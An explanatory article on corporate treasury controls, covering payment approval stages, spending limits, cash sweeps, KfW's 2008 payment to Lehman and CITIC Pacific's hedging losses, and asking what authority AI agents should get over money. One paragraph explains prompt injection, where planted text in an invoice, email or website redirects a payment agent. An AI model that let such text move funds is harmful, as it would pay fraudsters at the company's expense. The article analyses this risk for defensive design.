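# What automated corporate treasury systems teach about giving AI agents authority over money

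## How companies let people and software move money

Corporate treasury is the part of a company that manages its cash, bank accounts, borrowing, payments and financial risks. Treasurers make sure the company can pay staff and suppliers on time, and they invest cash it does not need yet. They also arrange hedges, financial contracts meant to offset losses if a price or exchange rate moves. In a small firm, one person may do all of this from a bank's website. In a large firm, the job can involve thousands of bank accounts in dozens of countries, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025). Software has done much of the routine work in large firms for decades.

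The software that companies use to move money acts within bounds such as limits on amounts, lists of permitted recipients and second approvals. Sometimes these bounds fail, as they did in Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading in 2012 and Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020. Companies now have to decide what authority to give general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to choose their own steps and operate tools such as email, a browser or a payment interface. The record of the older systems is the closest evidence companies have for that decision.

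### One payment, from invoice to bank statement

Suppose a manufacturer owes its packaging supplier €48,000. The payment goes through six stages (request, entry, approval, release, settlement and reconciliation), and the money moves only at settlement.

The request begins with the supplier's invoice. The accounts payable team compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the three agree, the company owes the money.

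A payment starts when a clerk, or a program that reads invoices, creates a record with the payee, account number, amount, currency and date. The account number should come from the company's stored supplier record, not the invoice, because anyone can print a new account number on an invoice. Anyone who can change the stored record can redirect every later payment meant for that supplier. *Treasury Compass 2026* (2026), the annual guide of ATEL, Luxembourg's association of corporate treasurers, includes strict procedures for changing bank details and segregation of duties among its defences against fraud. Segregation of duties means assigning the steps of a payment to different people.

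Approval brings in a second person, who accepts or rejects the payment. How many errors the approver can catch depends a good deal on what they see. They can catch a wrong account number if the invoice, the order and the supplier's payment history are on one screen, but very little if they get a batch of 300 payments with only a single total.

Release sends the instruction to the bank. Many groups do this through a payment factory, a central hub that checks, formats and transmits instructions from all the subsidiaries. In 2025, 59% of companies with revenues above $10 billion had one, according to a PwC survey that ATEL cites. The bank then checks whether it recognises the sender, whether the account holds enough money and whether the payee is under sanctions. For instant euro payments, the payer's bank must also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, and it reports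 a match, a close match or no match. According to ATEL's guide, this check, known as Verification of Payee, establishes only who owns the account, so a finance chief whom a fraudster has talked into paying that owner will still see a match.

During settlement, the banks move the money to the supplier's account, within seconds on an instant-payment system or by the next business day for an ordinary euro transfer. After that, the payer can generally recover a mistaken payment only if the recipient cooperates or a court orders its return.

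Reconciliation comes last. Staff or software compare the payments the company intended with those the bank recorded, match the €48,000 in the ledger to the €48,000 on the statement, and investigate any entries that don't match. This stage finds errors after the fact, which is a bigger weakness now that payments settle faster.

Payment errors are routine. ATEL gives the example of a treasury team that handles 4,200 payment instructions a month, and elsewhere suggests keeping errors and rejections under 0.5%. A team of that size could meet that target and still have 20 payments go wrong every month.

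### Limits, lists and second approvals

Companies attach a fairly small set of controls to these stages. The examples below all belong to the same manufacturer.

| Control | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction limit | The largest amount allowed in one payment or order | With a limit of €50,000, a payment of €48,000 passes and one of €52,000 does not |
| Cumulative limit | The largest total allowed over a period or across accounts, however many transactions make it up | With a limit of €200,000 a day, four payments of €48,000 pass and the fifth does not |
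| Allowlist | A fixed list of permitted recipients, accounts or instruments | With 600 suppliers on the list, even a €10 payment to a 601st fails |
| Dual control | One person or system prepares a transaction and another must approve it | A clerk enters €48,000, and nothing leaves until a manager approves it |
| Hard block | A control that stops a transaction and that the person who entered it cannot override | The clerk enters €480,000 by mistake, and the system refuses it |
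| Soft warning | An alert that the person entering a transaction can dismiss | The clerk enters €480,000, sees "ten times the usual amount", clicks OK, and the payment goes ahead |
| Exception | A transaction outside the rules for automatic processing, which waits for a decision | The invoice is for €48,300, the order was for €48,000 and the rules tolerate a gap of €240, so a person has to look |

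A per-transaction limit caps a company's loss only if something else limits the number of transactions. A clerk who enters one €50,000 payment a minute sends out €24 million in an eight-hour day. A program that makes one such payment a second sends out €1.44 billion in the same time, if the account holds that much. With a cumulative limit as well, the most that can leave is either that limit or the per-transaction limit times the number of payments, whichever is smaller. People work slowly enough to keep the number of payments low, but software doesn't, so nearly all the protection for software comes from the cumulative limit.

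The cumulative limit is also harder to build, because a system has to add up payments from every account in time to stop one that would exceed the limit. Many treasuries would struggle to do that. Of 142 large companies surveyed for Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Companies Overhauling Treasury Departments with AI and Other Digital Tools* (2026), about 40% ran treasury on several accounting systems with limited integration, and roughly one in five still relied on spreadsheets and manual processes. Companies like these may have no running total to check against a group-wide daily limit.

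Any limit also needs a rule for what happens when a payment exceeds it. A €50,000 limit can be a hard block or a soft warning, and someone reading the company's policy may be unable to tell which. Companies use soft warnings because unusual payments are often legitimate, and a company that blocked them all would miss payrolls and deadlines. With a soft warning, however, the person who made a mistake also decides whether the payment is correct.

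Under dual control, the person who enters a payment cannot also approve it. Banks widely recommend this, and U.S. Bank advises its customers to require dual approval for all payments. The protection depends on how independent the second check is from the first. If both people read the same wrong figure off the same screen, the second check adds little protection.

### Who may commit the company, and what the bank will accept

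The controls are based on two documents that outsiders easily confuse. The first, the delegation of authority, is the company's own table of who may commit how much money, and to what. In the manufacturer's table, a clerk may prepare payments but not approve them, the treasury manager may approve up to €250,000, the treasurer up to €1 million, and the treasurer and chief financial officer together up to €10 million. Anything larger goes to the board. Separate rows usually cover borrowing, hedging, guarantees and opening bank accounts.

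The bank mandate is an arrangement between the company and its bank that lists whose instructions the bank should accept, for which accounts, up to what amount and in what combinations. For example, any one of four named managers might be able to order payments up to €250,000, while larger payments need any two of them. The bank usually works from the mandate and never sees the delegation table.

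A company's payment policy and its bank mandate can become inconsistent. Suppose the board cuts the treasury manager's authority from €250,000 to €100,000 and nobody tells the bank. If the manager then sends a payment of €200,000, the bank pays it because the mandate still allows it, even though it breaks company policy. The bank can also pay on the instructions of a manager who left the company last month if the mandate still lists their name.

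A limit in a policy document depends on people knowing it, remembering it and choosing to keep to it, and the company typically learns of a breach afterwards. Software can enforce a limit before the payment leaves, but only on payments that pass through that software. A person's real limit is therefore the highest one on any route open to them. If the treasury system stops a manager at €100,000 but the manager can also log in to the bank's website, where the ceiling is €1 million, the manager can send €1 million. Someone who can both enter payments and edit the limits effectively has no limit.

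### Fixed rules and general-purpose agents

Most of the automation treasuries already use follows fixed rules. One of the simplest examples is the cash sweep, which automatically moves money between two accounts to bring one of them to a set balance. If the target is €100,000 and the account holds €340,000 at the end of the day, the sweep moves €240,000 to the company's main account. Because the rule involves only one formula and two accounts, a treasurer can write down beforehand everything it could do.

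Nobody can list in advance every action a general-purpose agent might take. An agent told to keep the accounts funded and pay what is due might pay an invoice, delay one, email a supplier, sell an investment or draw on a credit line, in an order that no one specified. It can do anything its tools and passwords permit. An instruction forbidding payments above €50,000 therefore has about the same effect as a limit in a policy document. It may well influence the agent, but the payment system will still process a payment of €60,000 unless someone has set a limit there too.

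Fixed-rule software and AI agents also take in different information. A sweep reads a balance from the bank. An invoice-matching program reads an amount, an order number and an account number, and any other words on the page have no effect on it. An agent reads the whole invoice, the covering email and perhaps the supplier's website, and a line of text in any of them can change what it does next. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. People have a similar weakness. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a supplier or senior colleague and emails staff to ask for money. Such attacks affected 74% of organizations in 2025, according to the Association for Financial Professionals in the United States, whose survey drew 465 responses from treasury professionals (Digital Transactions, *76% of U.S. Companies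 Were Subjected to Fraud in 2025*, 2026). This kind of persuasion has largely no effect on fixed-rule software, although the software will pay a fraudulent account number once a person has saved it in the supplier record.

Treasury software is also more predictable than an AI agent. The same balance always produces the same sweep, so a tester can try €99,999, €100,000 and €100,001 and be fairly confident about how the software will handle other balances. An agent may act differently when it repeats a task or when somebody rewords the request, and because its input can be any text, tests can only sample its behaviour. Predictable software can still do great damage, because it applies a wrong rule every time and at full speed, but an engineer can read the rule and find the fault.

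The case for agents is that they could do the work that fixed rules leave over. Treasury News Network's *Agentic AI* argues that rule-based automation depends on rigid logic and predefined sequences, whereas an agent can form a plan, adapt it to context and clear a queue of exceptions, turning to people only when a case calls for judgement. That would save labour, but it would also put the agent in charge of cases that the company's rules don't cover and for which nobody has yet decided the right answer.

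The two kinds of software are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because vendors have reason to blur the distinction. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash* describes "agentic treasury" systems that move balances above a set threshold into approved low-risk investments, bring the cash back when it is needed for payroll, and refer larger moves to a person. Apart from the forecasting, much of this is a cash sweep under a new name. A company that buys such a product and a company that gives a language model a bank login can both truthfully report that they use an AI agent to manage cash.

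### How far treasuries had gone by 2026

Published figures for agent use in 2026 range from 5% to 53%. The surveys asked different people about different things, and most of their publishers sell to treasurers.

The low figure comes from the narrowest question. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that 5% of finance teams used agentic AI for cash flow management, compared with 6% in 2025. Over the same year, the share using generative AI, which writes and summarises but does not act on its own, rose from 16% to 80%. The 6% figure probably comes from a survey of 375 chief financial officers at US companies with revenues between $250 million and $2.5 billion. PYMNTS's *CFOs Race the Clock as ‘Time to Cash™’ Becomes the New KPI* describes that survey as a joint project with two payments vendors, Bottomline and FIS. Cash flow management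 includes chasing late payments from customers as well as paying suppliers, so the share of companies whose agents could release a payment was presumably below 5%.

The high figure is from KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026*. KPMG surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries in March 2026, and 537 (53%) put their company at the "scaling" stage or beyond with agentic AI. The question covered the whole finance function, including planning and reporting, and KPMG's definition includes systems that plan, reason, act and learn "autonomously or semi-autonomously". A tool that drafts budget commentary for a person to accept could therefore qualify. KPMG acknowledges that its sample over-represents technology and financial companies, which are further along than most. The firm also sells advice on governing AI.

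Surveys closer to treasury report figures in between, and their results depend heavily on wording. In NeuGroup's *Treasury’s AI Push Runs Into a Familiar Problem* (2026), about a third of respondents were "using or experimenting with" agentic AI, which counts a brief trial the same as a live system. The respondents came from 120 member companies of NeuGroup, a membership network for treasurers, according to its *2026 Sector and Revenue Treasury Benchmark Report* (2026). Treasury News Network reports use at 22% of companies and 18% of treasury and finance departments, but gives no sample size, and the figures appear to date from 2025. Strategic Treasurer, the consultancy that ran the survey, owns the outlet.

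In the European Association of Corporate Treasurers' 2026 annual survey, which had 283 responses, 75 treasurers were already using AI in some form and 57% intended to within twelve months, ATEL reports. These figures don't show how many use AI agents, because the questionnaire grouped agents with artificial intelligence, machine learning and generative AI in a single item. Treasurers could answer only that they were already using, likely to use or unlikely to use these technologies, so one with a ten-year-old forecasting model would give the same answer as one with an agent that could access the company's bank accounts.

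In surveys that break AI use down by task, the tasks are mostly forecasting and checking. Almost half of the companies in the Crisil Coalition Greenwich survey expected to be using AI for cash-flow forecasting within a year, and a third for fraud prevention. *Tech in corporate treasury* (Miarka, 2026) ranks account reconciliation first, with more than half of the same 142 companies either using AI for it or planning to within twelve months. These plans may be optimistic, because when the same research group surveyed 119 large companies in July 2025, fewer than one in ten had built AI into daily work in areas such as forecasting and fraud detection (Miarka, 2026, *AI in corporate treasury*). A bad forecast does harm only once someone acts on it, so even heavy use of AI for these tasks is little evidence of how far companies trust it with payments.

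The most direct evidence on how much access companies would give AI agents is a small survey that is more than a year old. In July 2025 PYMNTS Intelligence asked 60 chief financial officers of US companies with revenues of at least $1 billion how much access they would give agentic AI. Access meant being able to view internal directories, such as lists of employees and vendors, and having permission to take actions such as initiating payments. None would allow substantial or full access, five would allow moderate access, 27 limited access and 28 none. Only four were using agentic AI at the time, so most were answering about something they had never tried, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, views in the trade press had changed little by October 2026, when PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026) described the near-term opportunity as automating the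 manual work around payments without giving AI authority to move money.

There are some signs that companies are moving past that line. Treasury News Network lists paying pre-approved invoices among the early uses of agents in treasury. At the manufacturer, an agent would release the €48,000 after people had decided on the payee and the amount.

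## Automatic cash sweeps and standing payments

Large companies often let software move cash between their own accounts without anyone approving each transfer. Two forms were common among the 142 companies in Miarka's survey: cash concentration, which gathers money from many accounts into one, and zero balancing, which brings the other accounts to zero every day. Standing instructions to pay outsiders also run without a new decision each time, but they can cost far more when circumstances change. On 15 September 2008, the German state development bank KfW made a scheduled payment of €319 million to a subsidiary of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, minutes after Lehman announced its bankruptcy.

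### How a sweep calculates a transfer

Sweeps usually run at the close of business, between a main account and the group's other accounts. In a zero-balance sweep, the target for each of the other accounts is zero. A target-balance sweep leaves some money in each, so that a subsidiary can pay its bills the next morning. Both follow the same steps:

1. Read the account's balance.
2. Subtract the target. A positive result is a surplus to move to the main account, and a negative result is a shortfall to cover from it.
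3. If the amount is below a set minimum, do nothing, because tiny transfers aren't worth the fees and bookkeeping.
4. If the amount is above a set maximum, move only the maximum, or hold the transfer for a person to check.
5. Check that the paying account has enough money, then post the transfer.
6. If the two accounts belong to different companies in the group, record a loan between them.

Suppose the manufacturer from the previous section has subsidiaries in France, Spain and the Netherlands. Each has a target of €100,000, and the sweep has a minimum of €10,000 and a maximum of €300,000 per transfer.

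| Account | Balance before | Surplus or shortfall | Transfer | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €340,000 | +€240,000 | €240,000 to the main account | €100,000 |
| Spain | €104,000 | +€4,000 | None (below the minimum) | €104,000 |
| Netherlands | −€60,000 | −€160,000 | €160,000 from the main account | €100,000 |
| Main account | €50,000 | No target | Receives €240,000, pays €160,000 | €130,000 |

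The group has €434,000 in total before and after the sweep. With a target of zero and no minimum or maximum, all of it would end up in the main account.

The order of the transfers matters because the main account starts with only €50,000 and can't cover the Dutch shortfall until the French surplus arrives. Oracle's *Target Balance/Minimum Balance*, a guide to the company's sweep software, explains that if the main account is short, the software either skips the transfer or sends whatever is available. If it sent what was available, the Dutch account would get €50,000 and stay €10,000 overdrawn overnight, although the group had plenty of cash. When several accounts are overdrawn, the software funds them in a preset order of priority.

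The sweep also creates debts. The parent now owes its French subsidiary €240,000, and the Dutch subsidiary owes the parent €160,000. At an interest rate of 3% a year, the French subsidiary earns €20 a day on its loan. The Singaporean bank DBS, in *Sweeping/ Zero Balance Account (ZBA)*, compares the arrangement to having a bank handle daily loans between group companies. The companies have to record these loans in their books every day, and most automate this from their bank statements.

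### Why nobody approves each transfer

A person approving the French transfer could do little more than repeat the subtraction, because the treasurer has already decided which accounts take part, what the targets are and how much may move. All the receiving accounts belong to the same group, so someone who tampered with a balance figure could send money to the wrong account but couldn't steal it that way.

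Most mistakes are also easy to undo. If the software misread the French balance as €430,000, it would calculate a surplus of €330,000 and move the maximum of €300,000. That would leave the French account with €40,000 instead of €100,000, and the next evening's sweep would send back the missing €60,000. The money would stay within the group, but the subsidiary might have to delay a payment or pay overdraft interest in the meantime.

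Changes to the settings deserve much closer attention than the transfers. In Oracle's software, the main account normally can't go below zero to fund the others. If someone selects the unlimited overdraft option, the software will cover the subsidiaries' overdrafts without limit. Each transfer will still follow the rules, even though the most important restriction is gone.

A sweep that tops accounts up can also weaken other protections. A company might keep only €100,000 in the Dutch account to limit what a thief could take. But if the sweep refilled the account every evening, a thief who took €100,000 a day would have €500,000 after five days. Banks let companies set internal credit limits on how much each subsidiary can draw, but according to DBS, these work more as warnings than as absolute limits, because most groups won't let a subsidiary go bankrupt.

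### Old balances, trapped cash and dependence on one bank

Sweeps go wrong when the balance is out of date. A bank that holds all the accounts can run the sweep after booking the day's last payment. Sweeps between banks have to run earlier, before the cut-off time for payments in that currency, and they rely on balance reports sent during the day. DBS estimates that this leaves a quarter to half of a day's collections unswept. Sweeping too much is more awkward. If the software reads €340,000 in the French account at 3pm and a €150,000 supplier payment leaves at 4pm, a €240,000 sweep based on the 3pm balance overdraws the account by €50,000. Public holidays can have a similar effect, because a subsidiary may spend on credit all day while its main bank is closed and doesn't top up the account that evening.

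National law can prohibit a transfer or make it very hard to reverse. DBS notes that Vietnam bans loans between group companies, India limits them and China requires a bank to act as intermediary. Some countries require companies to register cross-border loans, and the authorities may treat an unregistered loan as capital, which is extremely difficult to get back. ANZ's *Cash sweeping* warns that tax authorities also expect group companies to charge each other a market rate of interest, and some countries tax that interest.

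The loans change who bears the risk if a company in the group fails. Before the sweep, the French subsidiary had €340,000 in the bank. Afterwards it had €100,000 and a €240,000 claim on its parent. If the parent became insolvent that night, the subsidiary might be unable to pay its suppliers, even though it was profitable.

A company that keeps all its accounts at one bank gets the most accurate sweeps but depends more on that bank. On the day of Lehman's bankruptcy, the German financial regulator BaFin (2008) stopped Lehman's German bank from making payments. German public pension, accident and health insurers had about €565 million there, according to government figures in the Bundestag's *Bedeutung des Moratoriums gegenüber der Lehman Brothers Bankhaus Aktiengesellschaft für den Finanzplatz* (2008). A deposit protection fund covered the money, but a company with its main account at that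 bank would have had to find other cash for its payroll. Its sweep would also have kept trying to send money there until somebody switched it off.

### Siemens's programmable payments

The German engineering group Siemens uses a more flexible version of the sweep. It tested "programmable payments" with J.P. Morgan in December 2021 and made its first live one on 6 November 2023, according to Blockworks' *JPMorgan adds 'holy grail' payments feature as part of blockchain push*. Naveen Mallela, who ran the bank's digital-coin systems, described these payments as automated instructions for funds the customer controls, in an interview with Roberts (2023) for *JPMorgan Chase, Siemens, and FedEx show that blockchain finance is more than a buzzword*.

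Siemens had around 2,000 bank accounts, and its group treasurer, Peter Rathgeb, called managing them "a huge, manual task". Ledger Insights' *Siemens is first JP Morgan client to use JPM Coin programmable payments* describes a new system in which staff write rules through an "If-This-Then-That" screen in the bank's online treasury portal. A rule might top up the Singapore account from the American one whenever the Singapore balance falls below a set amount. The payment starts immediately, at any hour, without a person confirming it. According to J.P. Morgan's announcement of the test, companies keep spare cash in their accounts over nights, weekends and holidays, when no one in the treasury team is at work to move money, and automatic rules let them keep less.

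The limits on these rules are only partly public. J.P. Morgan's later case study says the rules cover allocating cash, funding group companies and concentrating liquidity. The rules run on blockchain-based deposit accounts in the United States, Germany and Singapore, in euros and dollars. Neither document gives a maximum for a single transfer or a day's total, or explains what the system does when a balance is wrong. The documents are therefore better evidence of which jobs Siemens was willing to automate than of how tightly it controlled them.

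The case study reports that Siemens more than halved its number of bank accounts and cash pools, cut internal management effort by 70%, halved its bank fees in 2024, and saves over $20 million a year. But these figures cover a whole programme of changes. In the United States, for example, Siemens replaced over 100 bank accounts with one, using virtual accounts to track each company's share, which would have saved money without programmable payments. The figures also come from Siemens staff, and the bank that sells the product published them and had little reason to include any errors.

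Faulty rules are more dangerous when a system runs at all hours. Suppose one rule tops an account up to €150,000 whenever it falls below €130,000, and another sweeps it down to €120,000 whenever it rises above €140,000. With a daily sweep, this conflict would cause one or two pointless transfers each evening. A system that reacts immediately could send the same €30,000 back and forth all weekend, while the treasury team was away, unless a cumulative limit stopped it.

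Mallela also described companies using programmable payments to pay shippers at different stages of a voyage. Such payments go to outsiders, so the company can no longer count on recovering the money after an error.

### KfW's payment to Lehman Brothers

KfW regularly used swaps to hedge against changes in interest and exchange rates. In July 2008 it agreed a currency swap with a Lehman subsidiary, in which the two sides exchanged euros and dollars and were to exchange them back on 15 September. KfW's *Form 18-K/A*, a filing with the US securities regulator, records that KfW paid €319 million early that morning and that Lehman failed to send the $500 million due in return. Some press reports gave the amount as €350 million, roughly the value of the missing dollars in euros.

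Prosecutors later found that the payment went out 14 minutes after Lehman announced its bankruptcy, according to The Local's *Prosecutors drop investigation of 'Germany's stupidest bankers'* (2010). The German government told parliament that it saw no need to warn KfW because the news came out early on 15 September and financial news services carried it.

News reports conflict on what KfW's staff knew beforehand. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported that an internal analysis had concluded that Lehman didn't "look so good", and that over the weekend officials saw no compelling reason to stop the payment (summarised in The Local's *KfW transfer to Lehman reportedly no mistake*, 2008). The tabloid Bild reported that KfW had decided by Friday 12 September to stop further transfers to Lehman, but that this one went ahead anyway (described in The Local's *Reporter meets one of 'Germany's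 dumbest bankers'*).

Prosecutors searched KfW's offices that October to find out whether managers had breached their duty by failing to block the payment, as Reuters' *Officials search KfW state bank in funds transfer probe* (2008) reported. In 2010 they dropped the case against six bankers for lack of evidence, and one prosecutor said the insolvency had come to the bankers as "a complete surprise". That is compatible with the Frankfurter Allgemeine's account, since the bankers could have known that Lehman was in trouble without expecting it to fail that night, but it is harder to reconcile with Bild's.

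It is also unclear who could have stopped the payment. A KfW spokesman said that the payment was automated and the bank couldn't halt it once approved, according to a contemporary news report reposted on the forum iTulip as *Why are they throwing money away?*. If so, KfW needed a way to recall approved payments. If Bild was right, KfW needed a way to get a decision to stop payments to the payment system. If the Frankfurter Allgemeine was right, staff could have acted but misjudged the danger, and a rule that held the payment by default might have protected the bank from their mistake.

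KfW's chairman had been in the job for two weeks and had not yet examined the bank's risk management systems. The supervisory board removed two managing directors who had been responsible for risk management at different times. Earlier, KfW's auditor had approved its risk management in the 2007 accounts, and Germany's federal audit office had found no major shortcomings in July 2007.

How much KfW eventually recovered is uncertain. The Local reported in 2008 that KfW would probably get only half the money back. According to its filing, KfW set aside €264 million for possible losses, but that covered all its dealings with Lehman, which the government put at about €536 million, including securities. Unsecured creditors in Lehman's US bankruptcy received about 41% of their claims overall, but the rate varied between Lehman companies, so KfW's rate may have been quite different.

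KfW later made a much larger mistake that apparently did far less damage. A configuration error caused it to send out as much as €6 billion, nearly 19 times the Lehman payment, but KfW said it got the overpaid money back, as Dawn reported. In these two cases, the damage depended more on whether the recipient could and would return the money than on the amount.

### When a standing instruction should stop

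KfW's payment passed the usual checks because the payee, amount and date matched a valid contract. But the approval depended on the assumption that Lehman would pay its side, and nothing in the payment process withdrew the approval when that stopped being true. A standing instruction therefore needs conditions that suspend it, as well as limits on what it can do.

Five weeks after the payment, the German finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) introduced such a condition for federal payments in its circular *Giroverkehr mit anderen Kreditinstituten als der Deutschen Bundesbank* (2008). The circular stopped automatic transfers to German banks that BaFin had placed under emergency measures. Officials had to immediately cancel payments already in the queue and ask recipients for another account. Anyone who still wanted to pay had to submit a written order marked "execute despite measure".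 This is close to a hard block, with a separate and visible procedure for overriding it.

The same rule would probably not have stopped KfW's payment, even if it had applied to KfW. The automatic hold covered only accounts with German bank codes, and the Lehman company that KfW paid was in New York. A simple check of the payee's name could also have failed, because the parent, Lehman Brothers Holdings, had announced its bankruptcy, while the payee was a subsidiary, Lehman Brothers Special Financing. A useful condition has to cover the whole corporate group and work quickly. A list of insolvent companies updated once a day would not have helped 14 minutes after the announcement.

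An earlier trigger would give staff more time, but it would also delay payments to companies that turn out to be sound. At 4% a year, a one-day delay on €319 million costs about €35,000 in interest. If paying a failed counterparty means losing half the money, waiting a day is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure that day is above roughly 1 in 4,500. By that measure, KfW should have held the payment over the weekend even on fairly weak evidence that its counterparty might fail. But this calculation leaves out penalties for late payment and damage to KfW's reputation. And if every counterparty held back payments, they could bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

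A better condition would not have required any prediction. Siemens's system at J.P. Morgan includes a form of settlement in which securities change hands only if the payment for them happens at the same time. Currency traders can use an equivalent arrangement called payment versus payment, under which KfW's €319 million would have left only if Lehman's $500 million had arrived.

Sweeps also need suspension conditions, though these can usually be simpler. The manufacturer could hold a transfer if the balance report is more than an hour old, if the main account's bank is closed or if a regulator has restricted either bank. It also has to decide what to do when this information is missing. If the regulator's list fails to load, continuing the sweep could move money to or from a restricted bank, but stopping it could leave the Dutch subsidiary overdrawn on payday. The treasurer might reasonably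 let small top-ups continue and hold large transfers to the main bank until someone has checked for restrictions.

Fixed rules like these can react to a regulator's notice or a late report, but they can't read a weekend's news and conclude that a bank is likely to fail. A language model might be able to, which is part of the case for giving one a role in managing a company's cash. That role could be limited to holding a payment until a person looks at it.

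## Automated currency hedging and the CITIC Pacific losses

A currency hedge is harder to undo than a cash sweep because it commits the company to exchange money with a bank weeks or months later at a rate fixed now. Software can carry out most of the steps in hedging, from adding up forecasts to sending orders to banks.

In 2008, finance staff at CITIC Pacific, a Hong Kong conglomerate, used currency contracts to protect the budget of an Australian mine, and the company lost HK$15.9 billion (about US$2 billion) on them. Because people chose and signed those contracts, the case is evidence about hedging limits but is little evidence of how software behaves.

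### From forecast to trade

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier sections has American customers who pay in dollars, while most of its costs are in euros. If the dollar falls before they pay, the same sales bring in fewer euros. The manufacturer can protect itself with a forward contract, an agreement to exchange a set amount of one currency for another on a future date at a rate fixed today. Its policy is to hedge between 50% and 80% of its net dollar income. If the hedged share leaves that range, the software trades to bring it back to the midpoint, 65%.

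In December, the software prepares a hedge for March:

1. **Collect the forecasts.** The subsidiaries expect to receive $14 million from customers in March and to pay suppliers $4 million.
2. **Net them.** The group can pay its suppliers out of its dollar receipts, so it only has to worry about the remaining $10 million.
3. **Compare existing hedges with the band.** The company has already agreed to sell $3 million in March. That is 30% of $10 million, below the minimum of 50%.
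4. **Calculate the trade.** The target is $6.5 million, so the company needs to sell another $3.5 million.
5. **Obtain quotes.** Three approved banks offer €0.898, €0.899 and €0.900 per dollar.
6. **Execute.** The software accepts €0.900, which brings in €7,000 more than the lowest offer.
7. **Confirm.** The bank sends its own record of the trade, and the company checks the amount, currencies, rate and date against the order.
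8. **Report.** The software adds the contract to the company's records and shows the treasurer the new hedge ratio of 65%.

Forecasts change constantly, so companies use a band to avoid trading on every small change and paying the banks' margin each time. They often leave part of the income unhedged because some forecast sales never happen.

### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose an American customer cancels a $5 million order in February. The company now expects net income of only $5 million in March but has agreed to sell $6.5 million, so its hedge ratio is 130%. It will have to buy the missing $1.5 million, so the extra sale is now a bet that the dollar will fall. If the dollar has risen to €1.00 by March, the company will pay €1.5 million for dollars that it must sell for €1.35 million, a loss of €150,000. If the dollar has fallen to €0.80, the company will gain €150,000.

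The software can correct this on its next run by buying back $3.25 million, which returns the ratio to 65%. But if the customer then reinstates the order, the software will sell the dollars again, and the company will have paid the banks' margin twice for nothing. The treasurer might want the software to wait for a person's approval whenever a forecast changes by more than, say, a quarter.

Errors in the data are harder to spot. If a subsidiary uploads its file of customer receipts twice, the forecast shows $28 million coming in and $24 million net. To hedge 65% of that, or $15.6 million, the software sells another $12.6 million. The treasurer's screen shows a ratio of 65%, inside the band, but the true ratio is 156%. A limit on the hedge ratio can't catch this error because the software calculates the ratio from the same wrong forecast. A fixed limit of $8 million in forward contracts for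 any one month would stop the order, and a comparison with the previous March might too.

### Limits on hedging

A hedging policy usually needs several limits, since each deals with a different problem. The manufacturer's might look like this:

| Limit | Example | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge ratio | 50–80% of the net forecast | Leaving too much income unprotected, or hedging sales that may never happen |
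| Amount | At most $8 million of contracts for any month | A forecast that is far too high |
| Duration | No contract longer than 12 months | Forecasts too distant to be reliable |
| Instruments | An allowlist containing only ordinary forward contracts | Obligations that staff or software can't value properly |
| Banks | Five approved banks with good credit ratings, and at most $20 million of contracts with each | The failure of a bank before it delivers its side |

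The amount and duration limits together still allow $96 million of contracts ($8 million a month for 12 months), so the company may want a lower cap on the total. It also needs a hard limit on the size of a single order.

The bank limit covers two kinds of loss. If a bank fails before the exchange, the company has to replace the contract at the current rate. Replacing the $3.5 million hedge would cost €350,000 if the dollar had fallen from €0.90 to €0.80. If the company has already paid its side when the bank fails, as KfW had with Lehman Brothers, it could lose the full amount.

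Companies also assign dealing, confirmation and accounting to different people. If a dealer sells $35 million by mistake instead of $3.5 million, a colleague who compares the bank's confirmation with the approved order should notice the same day. A dealer who also handled confirmations could miss the error again or hide it. The accounting team values the open contracts at market rates, because a dealer who valued them could conceal a growing loss by choosing a rate that understated it.

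Software needs the same separation, or the order, the confirmation check and the valuation could all agree because they rely on the same faulty record. The confirmation check should read the bank's own message, and the valuation should use prices from another source. A confirmation can still be accurate for a contract that the company should never have signed.

### The contracts CITIC Pacific signed

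CITIC Pacific made special steel, developed property and was building an iron ore mine in Western Australia. According to its *Annual Report 2008*, the mine would earn US dollars, but much of the cost of building and running it was in Australian dollars. A rise in the Australian dollar would therefore make the mine more expensive. The company could have hedged this risk with ordinary forward contracts to buy Australian dollars, and it did use some.

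Most of the loss came from more complicated contracts, chiefly "target redemption forwards". According to Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC (2014), each contract fixed a rate, called the strike, at which CITIC Pacific would buy a foreign currency over a set period. When the market rate was at or above the strike, the company bought a notional amount and made a profit, and the contract ended once its profits reached a set maximum. When the market rate was below the strike, the company had to buy a larger amount at the strike, and the contract continued however much it lost. The company also held a version that required it to take the weaker of the Australian dollar and the euro (Webb-site, *CITIC Pacific's time bomb*, 2008).

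A former assistant director of finance later testified that the company had wanted to lock in a better exchange rate than the market offered, according to the South China Morning Post's *How foreign exchange contracts blew up for Citic Pacific*. Banks could offer that rate because CITIC Pacific agreed in return to buy extra Australian dollars when they were worth less than the contract price. At first the company profited. It made HK$22 million after tax from its leveraged currency contracts in 2007, and those it held at the end of June 2008 were worth HK$53 million in its favour.

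CITIC Pacific then greatly increased its position. According to the annual report, contracts signed in the second half of 2008 caused HK$15.5 billion of the year's HK$15.9 billion loss. The South China Morning Post's *Former Citic directors signed off on 'demonstrably untrue' filing, SFC counsel says* (2015) reports a different date from a lawyer for the SFC, who told a tribunal that the company had bought 17 contracts in late 2007. The annual report is probably more reliable on this point because it divides the loss by when the company signed the contracts.

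By October 2008 the company could have to buy up to A$9.05 billion over the next two years, at an average of about 87 US cents. Each further one-cent fall in the Australian dollar could cost it about US$90 million. From late July to late October the currency lost about 37% of its value, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Hong Kong Market Misconduct Tribunal's CITIC Ruling* (2017). At 70 US cents, CITIC Pacific would overpay by 17 cents per Australian dollar, or about US$1.5 billion on the full amount.

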